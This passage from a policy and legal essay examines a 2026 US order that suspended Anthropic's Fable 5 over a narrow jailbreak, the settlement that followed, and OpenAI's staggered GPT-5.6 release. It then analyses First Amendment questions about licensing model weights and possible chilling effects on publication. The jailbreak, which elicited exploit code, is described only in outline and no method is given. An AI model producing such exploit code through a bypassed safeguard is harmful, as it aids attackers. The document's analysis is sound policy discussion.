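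Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that officials had given it only spoken evidence of a narrow jailbreak. It said a demonstration had found a few minor flaws, all of them already known. The company had not claimed that Fable 5 was impossible to jailbreak, and it doubted that any developer could make such a model. It had tried to prevent universal jailbreaks, which unlock a wide range of dangerous abilities, and said outside testers had not found one. Anthropic argued that if a narrow jailbreak was enough to recall a model, no company could release a new frontier model.

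Eighteen days later, Anthropic gave a fuller account in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). It said that in one case the model had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, which Anthropic had not mentioned on 12 June. The company had given the same task to eight other models, including one of its own small models and Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model with downloadable weights, and all eight produced the same demonstration. If these tests are right, the marginal risk of what Amazon's researchers had demonstrated was close to zero.

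The tests were Anthropic's own, however, and the company had reason to play down the problem because it had just filed confidentially to go public, after a funding round that valued it at $965 billion. A defender of the order could also object that the tests covered only what Amazon had found in two days. Someone with more time might have used the same opening to get something that weaker models could not provide. Anthropic thinks the opening was too narrow for that, but officials had to decide before anyone had investigated it thoroughly.

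Asked about Jassy's conversations, Kessler told Congress in July that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks, which Kessler attributed to CAISI, another part of the department. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers later tested both the old and the improved safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If so, the government's own specialists considered the safeguards strong, even though their weakness had supposedly justified the order. But the specialists might have held that view of the safeguards overall and still considered this jailbreak serious.

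Many security professionals took Anthropic's side. On 14 June a group led by Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, published an open letter asking the government to lift the order. They wrote that models like Mythos were "quite good" but "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws, and that other models could do what the jailbreak had allowed. SC Media counted 126 signatures shortly afterwards, and Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reported nearly 150 by 16 June. The signatories included executives at Sophos, Veracode and other security vendors, who wanted the best models for their own work. The group asked for rules based on scientific evidence and a democratic process, with restrictions kept to the minimum that public safety requires.

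Some critics found the letter inconsistent. Zack Korman, who co-founded an AI security company, pointed out that most defenders had never had access to Mythos, because Anthropic reserved it for Glasswing members. Davi Ottenheimer, a security specialist who also opposed the order, complained that some signatories had earlier presented Mythos as a threat and were now playing down its abilities. Anthropic had a similar problem, because it had spent two months telling the public how dangerous the underlying model was. Peter Girnus, a security researcher whom Kahn quotes, thought a company that describes its product as a munition should expect a government to believe it.

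### The settlement

Anthropic's technical staff met Commerce officials on 15 June, and its co-founder Tom Brown later negotiated with Lutnick. On 26 June Lutnick allowed the company to restore Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff. The list included more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. Fable 5, the version with more safeguards, stayed offline for longer. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), which drew on a copy of the letter granting access, reported that Lutnick could change the list at any time.

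On 30 June Lutnick lifted the licence requirement for both models, and Anthropic reopened Fable 5 to users worldwide the next day. The controls had lasted 18 days. According to Spencer Fane, the final letter recorded Anthropic's commitments to look for and deal with security risks, to work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and to report malicious activity. The detailed terms are not public. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. The letter set no criteria for doing so and gave the company no right to a hearing or appeal.

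Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new classifier that it said blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. The classifier also blocked more harmless requests than before during ordinary programming. Some users complained within days, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, a newsletter article from a publisher whose founder sits on Amazon's board.

The company also promised to give officials earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, and to set aside staff and computing power for joint research. It began work with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common way to rate jailbreaks. Its proposed scale rates a jailbreak by how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could find it. A government could use such a scale to decide when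 to intervene. In June the two sides had no such scale, and they were arguing about whether a jailbreak was serious without having agreed on what "serious" meant.

### GPT-5.6 and pressure without an order

On the day Lutnick partly restored Mythos 5, OpenAI announced GPT-5.6, a family of three models, but did not release it to the public. The White House had asked OpenAI to begin with a small group of customers. OpenAI submitted names and the government responded. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* puts the first group at around 20 organisations. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* (2026), two White House offices had raised concerns, and the administration hoped intelligence agencies would find threats before hostile users gained access. OpenAI released the models more widely in July.

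OpenAI described its cooperation as voluntary. It wrote in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that such a process should not become the long-term default, because it kept the best tools from users, including people who defend computer systems. The company had a commercial reason to want a wider launch. But it had also said publicly that the strongest of the models did not reach the "critical" level of hacking ability in its own safety rules, so the government was asking for more caution than those rules required.

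A company that agrees to a request has no order to challenge in court, and it may agree because it expects an order if it refuses. When a congressman asked what would make the next developer come forward voluntarily, Kessler said that companies now knew the department had "tools at our disposal" to limit the spread of their models. For a developer that has seen what happened to Anthropic, a White House request may have much the same effect as a halt power.

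Concern about hacking probably explains at least part of the policy. Within two weeks of the order to Anthropic, OpenAI also held back a model at the government's request, though it was not part of Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. Critics understandably suspected revenge against Anthropic, because the Pentagon had declared the company a supply-chain risk in March, after it sought limits on the military use of its models, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the June order. Only Anthropic faced a formal order with criminal penalties.

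### What critics and supporters drew from it

Most critics focused on the procedure. Raffi Krikorian, chief technology officer of Mozilla, accepted that the danger might be real but noted that officials had published no threshold or technical finding and offered no independent review. In *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, he asks for a stated threshold, written reasons, a way to contest the decision and outside checks. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, had used Mythos Preview to find bugs, so it had an interest in keeping access. Roytburg and Nolan (2026) report in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* that Dean Ball, a former adviser to the administration, saw an informal licensing system without consistent rules.

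Four House members from both parties sent Lutnick twelve questions on 18 June. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), they asked what evidence the department had, whether other models had the same abilities, whether it had given Anthropic a chance to fix the problem, and what would persuade it to lift the order. Two of the four, Obernolte and Lieu, introduced their own halt-power bills the following month, so they accepted the need for such a power. But orders under Obernolte's FRONTIER Act would expire, and the longer ones would need written findings, while the June order had no end date and gave no reasons.

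Anthropic similarly objected to the lack of a statutory process, not to a government power to block unsafe deployments, which Amodei had called for in an essay only days before the order. Critics of halt powers can therefore use the June case against secret and improvised orders, but they cannot count Anthropic as an opponent of halt powers in general. Zvi Mowshowitz, who had supported most of the core ideas in the Center for AI Policy's bill, went further in *The Once And Future Fable #3*. He thinks the White House needs to be able to demand that a model like Fable 5 go offline, and that Anthropic should have complied when first asked. But he also thinks Amazon's finding was not a real jailbreak.

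Supporters of the order can point out that the government acted one day after Jassy spoke to Bessent, and that within 18 days Anthropic had fixed the reported flaw and promised officials earlier access to future models. A Commerce Department spokesman said it had safeguarded security while keeping America ahead in AI. The timing fits the claim that the order brought about the fix, since Amazon had told Anthropic about the flaw before the government intervened. But if other models could do the same thing, as Anthropic found, attackers could use those instead, and the fix did little to stop them. The promise of earlier access may matter more, because it lets officials look for problems before release. However, Anthropic had already been giving the government such access for nearly two years, and a law could require it without anyone shutting down a model.

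Sacks had defended the order against Anthropic, but after the request to OpenAI he warned that restricting access to the best American models would endanger the country's strategy for winning the AI race, as Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* reported, and investors were also worried.

The June case offers less evidence about open models because Anthropic hosted both Fable 5 and Mythos 5 and could withdraw them. The order also came from Anthropic's home country. Another government could have blocked the models on its own territory but would have found it much harder to make Anthropic withdraw them everywhere. Eighteen days is also too short to show whether developers will move abroad or researchers will publish less.

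The order interrupted research inside Anthropic, though it did not forbid anyone to publish research. For two weeks the company's foreign employees could not lawfully use the models without a licence, and Rozenshtein noted that these employees might include some of the people needed to fix the flaw. A university laboratory with foreign doctoral students would have the same problem if the government imposed such a requirement on a model they were studying.

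## Academic freedom, free speech and the licensing of model weights

A university laboratory ordered not to publish an AI model could object that the order violated academic freedom, that it violated the researchers' right to free speech, or that the law exempts basic research from such controls. Critics of halt powers often conflate these objections, which rest on different rules and protect different people.

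### Academic freedom, the First Amendment and the research exemption

Academic freedom is mainly a norm that universities apply to themselves. In the United States, the standard text is a 1940 statement by the American Association of University Professors and an association of colleges, which entitles teachers to full freedom in research and in publishing the results. Universities write the principle into contracts and tenure rules, so its main effect is to protect professors from their employers. It does not protect a start-up or a volunteer who posts models from home, and it gives no one a legal right to defy a federal order.

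The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects the speech of companies and hobbyists as well as professors, but only against the government, so an AI company that forbids its staff to publish a paper does not violate it. The Supreme Court has called academic freedom a special concern of the First Amendment, but it has never settled whether professors have any rights that other speakers lack. A professor who challenged a halt order would therefore argue mostly as an ordinary speaker. The academic setting might still help, because *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) suggests that courts may give commercial research less protection.

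The Commerce Department's export rules exclude "fundamental research", so university researchers can usually discuss unpublished work with a foreign doctoral student without a licence. The exclusion depends on the kind of work and on whether the researchers are free to publish it. Because it is a regulation rather than a constitutional right, the department can rewrite it.

### The free-speech argument

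Critics were already making the constitutional objection in early 2024, when a Commerce Department agency asked for comments on open-weight models. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil-liberties group, replied that the government might need to tailor its policies to the First Amendment (CDT (2024) also listed many benefits of open models). The Abundance Institute's *Public Interest Comment* (2024) argued that the First Amendment limits the government's ability to restrict the publication and use of open models. In full, the argument runs as follows:

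1. Publishing research is speech.
2. Computer code is speech too, because programmers use it to explain ideas to one another.
3. Model weights are like code.
4. A rule that forbids anyone to release weights without a licence is therefore a prior restraint, which courts presume unconstitutional.

Courts accept that research papers are speech, but they only partly accept that code is. No court has ruled on whether model weights are speech. Even if they are, some licensing schemes would be lawful.

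### Research papers and the hydrogen bomb

American courts are more suspicious of a ban on publishing than of a penalty imposed afterwards, because a ban keeps the public from seeing the material at all. In *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), the Supreme Court said the chief purpose of the guarantee of press freedom was to prevent such bans. In 1971 it refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of the Vietnam War. Lawyers usually take the test for such bans from Justice Potter Stewart's concurring opinion, which would allow one only if publication would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country or its people.

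In *United States v. The Progressive* (1979), a federal judge in Wisconsin barred *The Progressive*, a political magazine, from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The article's writer had used unclassified sources, but the Atomic Energy Act treats information about the design of nuclear weapons as secret from the moment it exists, whoever produces it. The judge found the danger great enough to justify the ban, reasoning that information destructive enough could end the right to free speech along with the right to life. About six months later, a newspaper printed a letter containing much of the same information, and the government dropped the case before any appeals court had reviewed the ban.

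Supporters of research controls can cite the case as a precedent for restraining a private author who has seen no secret document. But Mark and Scher, who consider classifying AI research sound policy, doubt it would be easy to defend. In 1979 the government could show the judge what a hydrogen bomb does. Mark and Scher wrote in September 2025 that nobody had demonstrated comparable destruction by AI, and that there was no clear precedent for restraining publication because of a speculative risk, even an existential one. Their doubts deserve some weight because they run against their own side's interest. Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose draft treaty would ban whole lines of research.

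Such a ban would be even harder to defend than the 1979 order, because the judge in that case was considering a particular article, whereas the treaty would cover whole subjects.

### What the encryption cases decided

In the 1990s the United States controlled strong encryption as a munition. Daniel Bernstein, then a doctoral student in mathematics at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle, and the State Department refused him permission to publish the program or the paper describing it. He sued, and a trial court ruled that both were speech.

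In 1999 the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit, which covers the western states, also ruled for Bernstein, but more narrowly, considering only human-readable source code. It reasoned that cryptographers use source code to state ideas precisely and let colleagues check them, much as economists use graphs, and that the export rules gave officials too much discretion over who could publish it. The court then withdrew its opinion so that a larger panel could rehear the case. The rehearing never took place, because the government settled and let Bernstein post his work, according to Rozenshtein's *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (2024). The best-known ruling that code can be speech therefore has no legal force, although other courts still cite it.

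Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, challenged the same rules because he wanted to post encryption programs that showed how computers work. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to communicate. The court compared code to a musical score, which most people cannot read but musicians can. It then sent the case back to the trial court without deciding whether the rules were constitutional.

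In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit upheld a ban on publishing a program that unlocked the copy protection on DVDs. The court held that the First Amendment covers code that one programmer shares with another, even object code, the version that a computer runs. But it applied intermediate scrutiny, under which a restriction must serve an important government interest unrelated to suppressing speech and must not burden speech much more than necessary. The ban met this test because it targeted what the program did to DVDs.

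Of these rulings, only the withdrawn *Bernstein* opinion struck down a restriction. Mark and Scher found that later courts also tended to side with the government. For instance, an engineer accused of illegally exporting nuclear-reactor simulation software argued that code is speech, but a federal court in Arizona refused in 2008 to dismiss the charges.

The newest appeals ruling is the Third Circuit's February 2026 decision in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*. Defense Distributed, a Texas company, publishes files for making guns on 3D printers, and New Jersey had made it a crime to send such files to residents who are not licensed gun manufacturers. The company argued that all computer code is speech, but Judge Krause (2026), writing for the court, rejected this. Some code only makes a machine do something, as ransomware does, and the First Amendment does not cover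 it merely because someone could learn from reading it. Anyone who claims protection must show that the restricted use of the code communicates ideas. A court should consider whether the code is in a form people can read, how they use it, who is communicating with whom, and for what purpose.

Defense Distributed lost because its complaint did not explain what its files were or what they expressed, and the company had turned down a chance to add those details. The court did not decide whether a better complaint would have succeeded. Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026) argued that the ruling improved technology companies' chances of protection, because the judges confirmed that code can be speech.

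### Whether weights are like code

Rozenshtein, who later found the legal basis of the June 2026 order at least plausible, thinks weights fall clearly outside the First Amendment. An engineer can understand a short program by reading it but learns nothing from reading billions of numbers, and people exchange weights mainly so that computers can run them. Rozenshtein, who generally supports open models, allows two exceptions. Someone might post weights as a protest against regulation, and a ban on weights might stop people from using a model to speak or to receive information, although most people use models through a developer's servers and do not need the weights.

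Rozenshtein extended the argument with two other law professors, Peter Salib and Doni Bloomfield, in *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*, a 2024 Lawfare article defending SB 1047 against constitutional objections. They point out that weights are produced by a training process rather than written by a person, and that a safety law restricts them because of what they can do. Courts have upheld restrictions of this kind even on source code, which is far more expressive. But they would expect a court to strike down a law that forbade AI systems to criticise the government, and perhaps an approval process in which officials rejected every application unread or knowingly set standards nobody could meet. *Securing the Weights* (Trevino and Nikolich, 2026) also classes the sharing of weights as conduct.

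Paradis (2024), a partner at the law firm Steptoe who also lectures at Columbia, takes the opposite view in *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment*. To answer the argument that weights are just unreadable numbers, Paradis compares them to a digital photograph or a song on a CD, which are plainly speech even though nobody can read the files. A language model's weights encode the texts it learned from, and its developers choose those texts. A model trained only on Fox News transcripts would answer differently from one trained on MSNBC. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated social-media companies' choices about what to show users as expressive, and Paradis sees no principled reason to treat the selection of training data differently.

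If Paradis is right, a law that directly restricted a language model's size, development or distribution would have to pass strict scrutiny, which requires a compelling government interest and a narrowly tailored rule. Most laws fail this test, though Paradis notes that national-security laws sometimes pass.

Paradis is right that unreadability cannot settle the matter. But a photograph file always opens to the same picture, while a general-purpose model can produce almost anything, including statements its developers never considered or would reject. This makes the model more like a tool for composing speech than a finished work. The comparison with an editor fits best when a developer chooses texts to give a model a viewpoint, and less well when the developer collects much of the public internet and the government is concerned about whether the model can help someone make a pathogen.

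The argument is also limited to language models. Paradis assumes that a model trained on protein folding would get whatever protection scientific data gets. Some of the specialised biology models that worry security officials might therefore have a weaker claim to protection than an ordinary chatbot.

Legal writers disagree about which part of an AI system is most expressive. Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects training algorithms, which people write, discuss and teach, but not weights. Paradis would protect language-model weights more strongly than algorithms, which Paradis regards mostly as instructions, a category courts protect less. Mark and Scher support their view by comparing weights to object code, which, they write, the Ninth Circuit declined to protect in *Bernstein*. The comparison is less decisive than they suggest, because that court expressed no opinion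 on object code, as Krause points out, and the Second Circuit protected object code shared between programmers.

Under the Third Circuit's approach, the answer might depend on who releases the weights and why. Researchers who study what happens inside models need the weights to check one another's findings, and this checking resembles the peer review that impressed the judges in *Bernstein*. A university could describe this use in detail, which Defense Distributed failed to do for its files, while a company that releases a chatbot's weights so that businesses can run it cheaply would have less to describe.

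TechFreedom, a think tank that often opposes regulation of technology companies, makes a separate argument about what models write. *Why the First Amendment Protects Artificial Intelligence* (2026) relies on the public's right to receive information from any source, which the Supreme Court used in 1965 to protect Americans who wanted communist propaganda from abroad. This argument also applies to closed models, so customers who lost access to Fable 5 in June 2026 could have made it. But it supports a right to use a model, so it gives little help to someone who wants to publish weights while a hosted version remains available.

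### What a licensing law would need

Even if a court decided that weights are speech, a licensing law could survive. Cities license parades, for example, and American states once licensed films. The Supreme Court has allowed such schemes if, in Mark and Scher's summary, they have clear standards, prompt decisions, access to the courts and a burden of proof on the government.

Clear standards stop officials from refusing permits to people they dislike. In *Shuttlesworth v. Birmingham* (1969), the Supreme Court reversed the conviction of a minister who had led a civil-rights march in Alabama. The city had prosecuted him under an ordinance that let a city commission refuse a march whenever "public welfare", morals or convenience seemed to require it.

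Deadlines matter because an office that never answers can block speech without refusing it. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court required censors who wanted to ban a film to go to court quickly and prove their case. Any ban before the judge ruled had to be brief. In 1968 the Court rejected Chicago's procedure for films, which could take 50 to 57 days before a court became involved. In 1990 it struck down a Dallas licensing scheme for adult businesses, partly because the city could delay a decision indefinitely.

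A city that requires a permit for any large event in a park, whatever its message, does not have to follow the *Freedman* procedure, though it still needs adequate standards and the applicant must be able to go to court. A rule that covered every model trained with more than a certain amount of computing power would resemble the park permit, but a rule that depended on a model's answers to questions about viruses would be harder to call neutral. Mark and Scher expect a licensing law to contain both kinds of rule.

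*A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) calls it unclear whether weights are speech and proposes that any licensing law include First Amendment protections regardless. This would help supporters of halt powers, because the licensing agency would not have to start again if a court later decided that weights are speech. In the meantime, an agency with good evidence could still stop a dangerous release.

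Supporters might object to the deadlines, because nobody can recall published weights. If the law allowed release once the deadline passed, any danger the agency had overlooked would be permanent, but if the law kept the model blocked, the agency could prevent release by doing nothing. A procedure based on *Freedman* would address both problems by requiring the agency to allow release at the deadline or ask a judge for more time. A short freeze would keep the weights private until the judge decided.

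### An order against a university's release

Suppose a research group at a private university has trained a downloadable model further on virology literature. It plans to post the weights and training code with a paper describing the method, but the Commerce Department orders it to publish none of the three because the model might help someone make a virus more dangerous. Like the June letter to Anthropic, the order has no end date and does not explain the department's evidence.

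The weights would be the hard part of the case. The university would very probably win the dispute over the paper, unless the government could show that publishing the method would lead directly to a disaster. It would have a good claim that the training code is speech, because other researchers read it to understand and repeat the work. If a court agreed, it would probably apply intermediate scrutiny and ask what the code enables people to do.

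If the judge decided that the weights are speech, she could strike down the order because of its procedure alone. The procedure gives the university no standard for judging its model and sets no deadline for the department's decision. The university would also have to bring the lawsuit itself, and Congress has exempted most export-control decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, the usual basis for challenging a federal agency. The university could still bring a constitutional claim or argue that the department had exceeded its powers. If the judge decided that the weights are not speech, these defects would not matter under the First Amendment, though the university might have a separate claim that it was entitled to a hearing.

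If the FRONTIER Act covered the university's model, an order under it would be easier to defend, because the act defines the danger and provides for written findings and a quick hearing. The weakest point is the 45-day provisional order, which could last almost as long as the delay in Chicago. A court might accept that length because testing a model's knowledge of viruses takes longer than watching a film. Under the SAFE AI Act, much would depend on how precisely the federal standards defined an unacceptable danger. An official who could refuse any release that seemed too risky would have almost as much discretion as Birmingham's commissioners.

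Even if the government followed proper procedure, a court would still have to decide whether the model was dangerous enough to block. Under strict scrutiny, the answer could depend on the model's marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds to that of models already available. If people could already download other models that gave the same help with viruses, blocking this one would do little for public safety, and the university could argue that the order was not narrowly tailored. The government would have a much stronger case if its tests showed that the new model could do something the others could not.

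Mark and Scher think the government could also rely on *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010). In that case the Supreme Court let Congress forbid Americans to train designated terrorist groups, even in peaceful methods of resolving conflict, without proof that an attack was imminent. Mark and Scher compare such training to an open release that gives dangerous people new abilities. But the Court stressed that the law covered only speech directed to those groups or coordinated with them. A university that posts weights for everyone is not working with terrorists, so the precedent gives more support to the government's interest in preventing attacks than to a ban on general publication.

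### The fundamental-research exclusion

The university might not need a constitutional argument if export law did not apply to its work. Export law's exclusion for fundamental research goes back to National Security Decision Directive 189, which the Reagan administration issued in 1985. Under the directive, the results of basic and applied research that scientists ordinarily publish should remain unrestricted as far as possible. If national security requires control over federally funded research at a university, the government should classify the research. The government may not otherwise restrict it "except as provided in applicable U.S. Statutes", so the directive would not stop Congress from passing a licensing law.

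The export rules likewise exclude the results of research in science, engineering or mathematics if scientists ordinarily publish such results and the researchers intend to do so. The exclusion holds even when a colleague comes from a country such as China, according to Mayer Brown's *Fundamental Research, National Security, and the Quiet Shift Facing Universities* (2026). An order like the June letter adds a licence requirement to an item that export law already covers. A university that intended to post its weights could argue that they are a research result, so the department had no power to send the letter. The department might answer that a finished model is a product, whatever the purpose of the research that produced it.

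A project loses the exclusion when its researchers accept restrictions on publication for commercial or national-security reasons. A sponsor's right to veto a paper would end the exclusion, but a short review to remove the sponsor's secrets or protect a patent would not. Keeping the weights for a spin-off company would also put them outside the exclusion. The same might happen if a cautious laboratory published its paper but gave the weights only to researchers it had vetted, because the department could say that the laboratory did not intend to publish the weights. The rule may therefore favour full publication over a more careful release.

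The exclusion also covers only what the research produces, not controlled technology that a laboratory brings in to do the work. A laboratory whose foreign students were using Fable 5 in June 2026 could not have relied on the exclusion, because the model came from Anthropic.

Mayer Brown warned in March 2026 that the government might be narrowing its long-standing approach when a project or foreign partner seemed risky. It cited new conditions on National Science Foundation grants, closer checks on foreign gifts to universities and new Defense Department security measures for fundamental research. One bill in Congress would deny federal money for fundamental research with Chinese universities that support China's military. Congress rejected another proposal that would have required universities to track some researchers after they left.

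Most of these measures attach conditions to federal money and don't change the definition of fundamental research in the export rules. Mayer Brown sells advice on complying with them, so it has a reason to stress the danger. But few American laboratories could do without federal grants, so a group might keep its legal freedom to publish and still have to choose between a grant and a Chinese co-author. The Commerce Department could also change the exclusion for fundamental research itself, and Congress has exempted the department from the usual requirement to seek public comment first.

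### What the courts have left open

The First Amendment protects research papers, and the government has almost never met the test for blocking one before publication. It also protects source code when people use it to communicate, though courts often let the government restrict what the code does. No court has decided whether model weights are speech.

The next important ruling on code may come from the Supreme Court. In August 2026 Defense Distributed (2026) asked the justices to decide whether the First Amendment covers all communicative code or only code with further signs of expression. New Jersey at first declined to respond, but the Court requested an answer in September, and the state filed its opposition on 25 November (*Defense Distributed v. Davenport*, 2026). As of early December, the justices had not said whether they would hear the case. A win for the company would help open-weight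 developers, but they would still have to persuade a court that weights are communicative.

Current AI cases mostly don't address whether a government can stop a developer from publishing model weights. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, discuss whether states may force developers to publish information, with California as an early test. Kosseff (2026), in *Musk's Minnesota Deepfake Fight Could Define AI's First Amendment*, writes that a case about Minnesota's ban on AI "nudification" may settle what a company must know or intend before it is liable.

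Judges might also be reluctant to obstruct the government if they believed a model was dangerous. Mowshowitz, in *The Once and Future Fable 5*, expects them to reason that the Constitution is "not a suicide pact". The *Progressive* case offers some support for this prediction, because the judge blocked an article its author had compiled from public sources.

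## Whether halt powers discourage publication

Critics of halt powers also worry that researchers will withhold papers and models for fear of an order, even when no order would have blocked them. Lawyers call it a chilling effect when people refrain from lawful activity because they fear that an official might apply a rule to them. Courts cannot review these cases, because they can review an order only after a government has issued it and someone has challenged it.

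### The argument and how to test it

The argument has three premises. The scope of a halt power is uncertain, so a developer cannot tell in advance whether officials will consider a model dangerous. The penalties are high. Researchers and small developers are cautious because they have no legal department and earn little or nothing from a free release. If all three premises are true, some researchers and small developers will leave lawful work unpublished.

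Suppose a laboratory thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that posting a model will bring a $1 million penalty. The expected cost is $10,000, plus any lawyers' fees. A company that sells access to its model might ignore that sum, but the laboratory would earn only citations and goodwill, while most of the benefit would go to the people who download the model. The laboratory might therefore hold back a release worth far more than $10,000 to the public.

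The penalties can be high. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) describes EU fines with a ceiling of at least €15 million, which could exceed a small company's annual revenue, though the Commission must keep fines proportionate. The rules differ more in how much uncertainty they create. California's SB 53 applies above a stated amount of computing, whereas the June 2026 letter to Anthropic gave no criteria.

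A developer who holds back a model that could help someone build a weapon is doing what the law intends, so critics have to show that the unpublished work was lawful and reasonably safe. Outsiders can rarely judge this because they have not seen the work. Supporters can also argue that some excess caution about releasing model weights is worth accepting, since nobody can recall them once they are released.

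The best evidence would compare people exposed to a rule with similar people who were not. Suppose developers covered by a new law released 20 models in the year before it and 18 in the year after, while developers it did not cover went from 20 to 26. If both groups would otherwise have grown equally, the law prevented eight releases. Counting only the drop among covered developers would put the figure at two. Longer delays before publication would also be evidence of an effect if they grew only among the covered developers.

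Such a comparison is difficult in AI. The EU's rules apply to American and Chinese companies that offer models in Europe, so foreign developers are not an unaffected comparison group. A researcher could instead compare models just above and just below a computing threshold, but few companies train models that large, and some might keep a training run below the threshold to avoid the rules. A cluster of models just below the threshold would suggest that the rules had changed behaviour, but not necessarily that anyone had published less.

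Surveys and open letters are weaker evidence, because people choose whether to respond or sign and many have an interest in the outcome. Letters also usually record what the signatories expect to happen. Ithaka S+R, a research organisation, did ask about past behaviour when it surveyed American academics in late 2025 about state laws on "divisive concepts", such as critical race theory. *The Impact of State and Federal Policies on Academic Researchers* reports that 29 per cent of researchers in states with such laws said they had avoided certain research topics because of state law or policy.

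Those laws mainly restrict teaching, so the answers suggest that caution had spread to activity the laws did not regulate. Computer scientists were about as likely as social scientists to report this caution. But the response rate was under 3 per cent, and people who felt threatened may have been more willing to answer. The survey supports the idea that researchers can be cautious, but its percentages are weak evidence about AI.

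### What academics said in 2023 and 2024

Mozilla's *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness*, from autumn 2023, has 1,821 signatories, including Deborah Raji of Berkeley, Arvind Narayanan of Princeton and the security specialist Bruce Schneier. They accepted that people could abuse open models, but said the same was true of closed ones. They called it "naive at best, dangerous at worst" to think that only tight proprietary control could protect society, and described openness as "an antidote, not a poison".

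The statement's signatories warned that rushing into the wrong kind of regulation could concentrate power and hurt competition. They did not predict that researchers would stop publishing, so critics who cite the statement as evidence of a chilling effect are reading too much into it. The signatories included Yann LeCun of Meta, Arthur Mensch of Mistral and Anjney Midha of Andreessen Horowitz, whose companies had money at stake in open models.

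California's SB 1047 prompted more specific predictions. In August 2024, academics from seven University of California campuses signed a statement against the bill, together with postdoctoral researchers and graduate students from Stanford and the University of Southern California. According to CalChamber (2024), a business lobby that also opposed the bill, the signatories expected it to discourage open-source releases and so harm research. They criticised "the insufficiency of near-term carve outs for open-weight models", which suggests they did not trust the exemptions to last.

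Fei-Fei Li made the best-known version of the argument that month in *‘The Godmother of AI’ says California’s well-intended AI bill will harm* (2024). She wrote that developers could not predict every use of a model and that liability would force them to "pull back and act defensively". The bill's "kill switch", she argued, would make programmers "much more hesitant to write code and collaborate". She predicted a "death knell" for academic AI, but conceded that academic models fell below the bill's threshold.

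Li's warning about universities therefore depends mostly on what companies do. If Meta stops posting weights, computer science students lose a model to study even if nobody at their university fears the law. This would be a real loss, but researchers would have to count company releases rather than academic papers to detect it.

Supporters of the bill, including the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, replied that the amended kill switch did not apply to copies outside the developer's control. In its analysis, a California Assembly committee told the open-source community to "rest easy". But a chilling effect depends on what people believe a law does, so a mistaken belief could still have discouraged publication until someone corrected it.

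Mozilla, Hugging Face and EleutherAI, a non-profit group that publishes open models, were more specific about what they found uncertain. In a letter of 8 August 2024, they objected that developers had to give "reasonable assurance" against critical harm, a standard the bill defined only as less than full or practical certainty (Mozilla 2024). They also objected that a new state agency could later change which models the law covered. Legislators addressed both complaints that month by dropping the agency and changing the standard to reasonable care.

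Some opponents found the "reasonable care" standard just as vague. In a comment on *Open Letter*, a petition asking Governor Newsom to veto the bill, Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute wrote that companies would have to guess what courts would consider reasonable. He expected them to copy one another's safety practices to avoid liability. This would be a different chilling effect, since companies would still publish models but stop trying new ways to make them safe.

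By mid-September 2024, 228 people had signed the petition, warning of a "downstream chilling effect" on investment and small businesses. Professors were listed first, but many signatories were company founders, investors or employees. Some of the professors also had business interests. LeCun signed as a New York University professor while he was Meta's chief AI scientist, and Ion Stoica and Matei Zaharia of Berkeley had co-founded Databricks, which sells tools for building on open models.

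Several signatories predicted that developers would withhold weights. Siddhartha Jain, a researcher at Nvidia, wrote that the bill would make it "far too risky" for large organisations to release them. Jeffrey Quesnelle, the founder of the open-model developer Nous Research, said the company had already begun moving its offices out of California, but did not say that it had held back a model.

Academics also signed letters on the other side. *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (2024) called SB 1047 "the bare minimum" for effective regulation and noted that it had no licensing regime. Even without one, a developer could have feared a lawsuit. Newsom vetoed the bill, so nobody could test the predictions.

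### Releases withheld from Europe

Some evidence comes from Europe, where companies have withheld models and given legal reasons. In a letter published by the House Science Committee Democrats, Representative Zoe Lofgren argued against SB 1047 by warning that companies might not release models in California. She cited Meta's decision to keep its multimodal models, which process images as well as text, out of Europe.

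Meta's dispute was about data protection. It had planned to train its AI on Europeans' public posts on Facebook and Instagram, and sent over two billion notifications telling users how to object. According to CEPA, a think tank, Meta paused the plan after Ireland's data regulator objected, and also decided not to launch its latest multimodal model in Europe. Meta launched a text-only version of its assistant there in March 2025 and began training on European posts that May. But the licence for its Llama 4 models, released in April 2025, still excluded developers in the EU from the multimodal versions.

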